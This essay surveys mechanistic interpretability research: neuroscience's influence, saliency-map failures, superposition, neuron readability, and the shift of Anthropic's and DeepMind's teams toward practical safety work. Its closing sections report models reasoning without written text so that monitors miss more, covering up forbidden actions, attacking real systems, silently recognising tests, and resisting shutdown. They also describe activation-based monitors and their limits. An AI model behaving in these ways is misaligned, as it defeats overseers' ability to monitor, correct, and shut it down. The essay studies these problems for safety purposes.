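Leavitt and Morcos, who both trained as neuroscientists, note in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that the practice of measuring a neuron's selectivity came from neuroscience. They criticise how interpretability researchers have used it, but don't say whether their own training ever misled them.

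Physicists who write about the field mostly explain why their methods should transfer. They recommend, among other habits, working with a rough theory until a better one is found. Between 1900 and 1925, physicists used a set of rules about which orbits an electron could occupy. They knew the rules made little sense together, but the rules helped Werner Heisenberg find the theory that replaced them.

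The most detailed account of a change of mind comes from Nick Cammarata, who worked with Olah on the early circuits research and is now at the interpretability company Goodfire. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata gives up a belief in superposition, but interpretability researchers themselves had promoted that belief.

### Was the search for clean mechanisms a mistake?

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that the aim of mechanistic interpretability was itself wrong, because neural networks are complex systems in which huge numbers of parts interact weakly and nonlinearly. They point out that meteorologists don't predict the weather by following single molecules, and that few psychologists explain behaviour by adding up the contribution of every neuron.

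They also argue that a useful explanation would have to be impossibly short. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while an explanation a person can keep in mind might fill a kilobyte, a billionth as much. If a description that short captured the model's behaviour, engineers could probably have built a much smaller model. Short descriptions also tend to leave out rare cases, where safety problems often arise.

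Hendrycks and Hiscott list methods that excited researchers and then disappointed them, including the top-example method that misled people about BERT. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the parts of Chinchilla involved in one task, but those parts did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. In March 2025, DeepMind gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority after they did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

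The argument about length is convincing for describing a complete model, but much less so for describing one behaviour. The formula for modular addition fits on one line, and removing everything the formula leaves out lowered the network's loss. The evidence on rare cases is mixed. Gao and colleagues' short account of the bracket circuit correctly predicted mistakes by the complete model, but many of the pronoun circuits failed when both people had the same gender, the kind of omission Hendrycks and Hiscott warn about.

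Hendrycks and Hiscott don't blame neuroscience or physics for the error. They think mechanisms appeal to AI researchers because those researchers are mathematically inclined and like neat explanations. Their AI Frontiers essay even takes its remedy partly from a physicist, Murray Gell-Mann, who advised looking for general rules at the level where most things stay constant. They favour representation engineering, which reads and alters patterns of activity across many neurons. They argue that single parts matter less than their organisation, because models often behave much as before when researchers remove whole layers. Self-repair weakens this evidence, because the rest of a network may compensate for the loss of a layer that normally does a great deal.

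In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues reject the charge of reductionism. Biologists describe mechanisms made of organisms, organs, cells or molecules, depending on their question. By this standard, a pattern across thousands of neurons can also be part of a mechanism, so representation engineering isn't clearly an alternative to mechanistic work. This answers the objection in principle, but it doesn't improve the track record.

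### Had neuroscientists already learned these lessons?

Another possible explanation is that interpretability borrowed its ideas from decades-old neuroscience. Hu and colleagues come closest to saying so. They describe how neuroscientists moved from studying single selective cells to studying the information that many cells carry jointly, and then to how the activity of a whole population changes over time. They write that despite these precedents, research on image networks followed "a remarkably similar historical path".

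The dates partly support this. Apostolos Georgopoulos and others published on population coding in 1986, 28 years before Zhou and colleagues looked for object detectors in single units. Young and colleagues warned in 2000 about inferring a structure's function from lesions, long before anyone measured self-repair in language models.

Neuroscientists had less of a lead in distinguishing the information a system uses from the information researchers can read from it. In 2018, Tijl Grootswagers and others found that they could read an object's category from activity across much of the human visual system, but only some of that activity predicted how people categorised the object. By 2021, studies of language models had found something similar. Abhilasha Ravichander and others showed that models can encode grammatical properties their task doesn't require, and Yanai Elazar and others showed that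 how easily researchers can read a property from a model is a poor guide to how much the model depends on it.

More knowledge of neuroscience might not have been necessary or sufficient to avoid these mistakes. Connectionists had argued for distributed representations in the 1980s, so machine learning researchers could have found the main objection to single neurons in their own field's literature. Up-to-date neuroscience can also mislead. The search for a language network inside language models used a method that brain-imaging researchers still rely on, but Hanna and colleagues pointed out that the method may have just selected units with unusually large activations.

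### Similar mistakes with home-grown methods

Machine learning researchers also misled themselves with their own tools, such as saliency maps. A saliency map highlights the parts of an input that supposedly mattered most to a network's decision, usually by calculating how sensitive the output is to each pixel.

Leavitt and Morcos review what went wrong with saliency methods. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and others replaced the weights of trained networks with random ones, and trained other networks on shuffled labels. Many saliency methods still produced nearly the same maps. The maps often resembled the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use the network. People naturally notice edges, so the maps looked right to them. In another experiment, showing people saliency maps didn't help them predict how a network would answer questions about images.

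People can make this mistake without having a theory of the brain. Leavitt and Morcos attribute it, and much of the work on single neurons, to attractive pictures and untested intuition. They use the bell curve to show how intuition fails in many dimensions. In one dimension, most values lie near the average, but in 1,000 dimensions, if each coordinate has a standard deviation of 1, almost every point lies about 32 units from the centre, so the distribution resembles a soap bubble. A layer's activations also have many dimensions, and a single neuron is easier to think about, whatever one has studied.

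It is therefore hard to say how much neuroscience is to blame. The field provided a vocabulary and a respectable precedent for studying selective neurons, but computer scientists had their own reasons to find the method attractive.

### Did expecting a mess mislead people too?

Wentworth thinks that many people made the opposite mistake of expecting networks to contain nothing like the interpretable structures that Olah's team found. In Wentworth's view, people who look closely at networks keep finding relatively simple structure, as biologists did in living things, though often not the structure they had predicted.

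Superposition is an example, if Cammarata is right. *Zoom In* showed a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata and Olah, who found the circuit in 2019, thought the network was storing the car feature in a combination of neurons that later neurons would read back out. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination.

Cammarata also blames InceptionV1's almost unreadable last layer on its architecture and the weak tools of the time. In a model with an improved architecture but the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

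The change in language models is just as large. In 2023, a rater could not form any hypothesis about the median neuron in Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model. Cammarata's preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a much larger open model, suggest that about 90% of neurons have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. These figures count a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Many apparent mixtures come from neurons whose meaning branches out as they develop. One neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

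Cammarata acknowledges that the exact percentages depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one job. If one defines related meanings broadly enough, almost any neuron would seem to do only one job.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, reduce this worry by testing whether descriptions of neurons predict anything. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, removing the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations raised the loss by only 2.9%, which partly justifies their focus on strong activations.

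Tigges and colleagues then gave an AI judge a neuron's description and asked whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. The judge was right 95% of the time, but the test was fairly easy because the alternative was random text. In a harder test, they ablated a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values simulated from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired in that test. They still accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

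In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) look at what a neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B helps produce the word "John" whether the topic is John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, or the writer of the Gospel of John. The neuron seems to mix unrelated topics if one looks only at its inputs, but its effect is the same in both cases. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. Rarely contributing two unrelated concepts at once is a weaker condition than monosemanticity, since a neuron could still contribute one concept on one input and an unrelated one on the next.

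Other results better fit the expectation that networks are messy. Nikankin and colleagues found that language models do arithmetic using a large collection of separate rules, and most of Zhong's small networks fitted neither the Clock nor the Pizza description well. Together, the results are evidence against both the view that networks are hopelessly tangled and the view that they are easy to understand. To place a large model between these views, researchers would need to know how long an explanation must be to account for most of the model's performance.

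### Biology for the parts, physics for the averages

Some researchers think biology and physics are each a good guide to a different level of a network. Simon and colleagues want their theory, learning mechanics, to cover training and large-scale averages while interpretability studies the structures inside the network. They expect the theory to break down for many small or hand-built networks. Olah has compared the elegance of machine learning to that of biology rather than mathematics or physics.

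Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, told the podcaster Robert Wiblin in July 2025 that interpretability is trying to be "the biology of AI". Training adjusts a network trillions of times to improve its performance, much as evolution adapts organisms for survival, and neither process selects for results that people can understand. Biology has few elegant laws, but Nanda points out that it is still an extremely productive science.

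This division fits many of the cases. Researchers can't tell what a neuron represents from the curvature at which training settles, or predict a larger model's loss from a circuit for closing quotation marks. But some informative results needed both levels. Nanda's team explained the sudden jump in grokking by identifying a circuit and then following its growth through training, and Liu and colleagues derived a scaling exponent from how features overlap. Simon and colleagues hope for more results like these, and expect a theory of training to give interpretability firmer foundations.

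Comparing neural networks with biology helps little in choosing a method, because the neuron doctrine and lesion studies themselves came from biology. Physics-style laws about averages also have limited use in safety work, since a single oddly worded prompt can make a model misbehave.

### Testing a claim about where facts are stored

To avoid repeating these mistakes, Leavitt and Morcos want researchers of any background to state hypotheses that could turn out to be false. They show how to improve one in stages. The first version claims that selective neurons are the "foundation" of how a network works, which is too vague for any result to contradict. The second predicts only that such neurons exist, and the third predicts that ablating them will lower accuracy.

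The strongest version predicts that ablating curve-selective neurons will hurt recognition of round objects in proportion to the neurons' selectivity. It also includes the rival hypothesis that the network relies more on directions that mix several neurons, in which case ablating those directions should do more harm than ablating single neurons.

The claim that middle MLP layers store facts can be tested the same way. "Middle layers are central to knowledge" is too vague to test, but a stronger version predicts that edits work best in the layers where causal tracing locates a fact. Hase and colleagues' results contradict that prediction.

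Hu and colleagues propose a preliminary principle about measurement, numbered zero, and five principles about what different kinds of evidence can support. The table applies all six to the claim about facts.

| Principle | Question about facts | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Results depend on how one measures | Does another way of locating facts change the conclusion? | Hase and colleagues got much the same result by setting MLP outputs to zero |
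| 1. The unit of explanation is itself a hypothesis | Are layers the right unit? | Shone and Dunlap found that changing a fact usually takes many neurons, which generally represent related concepts |
| 2. A system may not use all the information it contains | Does the model use what these layers carry? | Restoring them recovers part of the right answer's probability |
| 3. Having an effect differs from having a particular role | Do the layers store the fact, or help in some other way? | Still open, because an edit can work by overriding the old fact |
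| 4. Separate roles must fit together | How do the layers combine? | Layers add to a running total, and attention seems to carry the result to the end of the prompt |
| 5. Look for what stays the same | Does the pattern hold elsewhere? | It appears in other kinds of language model, but the layers vary between facts |

Nanda gave Wiblin an example of the uncertainty about roles. Suppose someone edits a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. If a prompt mentions the tower and then asks where Barack Obama was born, the model may answer "Rome". Replacing one fact cleanly shouldn't have this effect, so the edit has probably added a very strong new association and left the old one in place. This matters for safety because developers who think they have deleted knowledge about bioweapons may only have suppressed it, and anyone with full control of the model can undo that quite easily.

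Hu and colleagues don't expect one study to answer all these questions or address them in order. Even careful work on all of them may not settle a dispute. The two teams that studied group multiplication had full access to tiny networks and still disagreed about the algorithm.

### Anthropic turns to nearer goals

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey reports that the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted substantially over the past year. The team had mainly been trying to understand networks completely, by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. This proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing models at other levels of abstraction.

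Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who monitor only a model's text may miss more. Claude and other models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to find out why.

One method suited to this work turns activations into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method exposed cases in which the model apparently registered its situation as a test without mentioning it.

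A good reconstruction shows that the text carries information about the activation, but the text's ordinary meaning may still be inaccurate, so the team checked its findings with other methods. Lindsey reports that Anthropic now uses monitors based on such tools in production, though they aren't reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda, Lewis Smith and six colleagues describe moving from ambitious reverse engineering to work that tries to solve safety problems directly. Nanda told Wiblin about a case that shows the appeal of this approach. A model seemed to resist being shut down, so the team read its written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether to finish its maths problems first. When they changed the prompt to say that allowing the shutdown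 mattered more, the resistance disappeared, so they didn't need to examine the model's internals.

The strongest reason to keep the more ambitious aim is that partial understanding can't rule out problems in the part of a model that nobody understands. Wiblin suggested to Nanda that deception could go undetected in the last 10% or even 1%. Nanda answered that no safety method will provide certainty, so developers should combine several imperfect ones. That is sensible advice for developers who will release models soon, but it doesn't show that a much fuller understanding is unattainable.

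Cammarata thinks the outlook for such an account is far better than the field had feared. If most neurons are readable, researchers can study the network directly, using AI agents to run large numbers of experiments, instead of first training a second network to untangle it. Anthropic hasn't abandoned this line of work either, since Shone and Dunlap published their defence of neurons on one of its blogs ten days before Lindsey's announcement. But most of the new evidence is about individual neurons, and a complete account would also have to explain how huge numbers of them work together.
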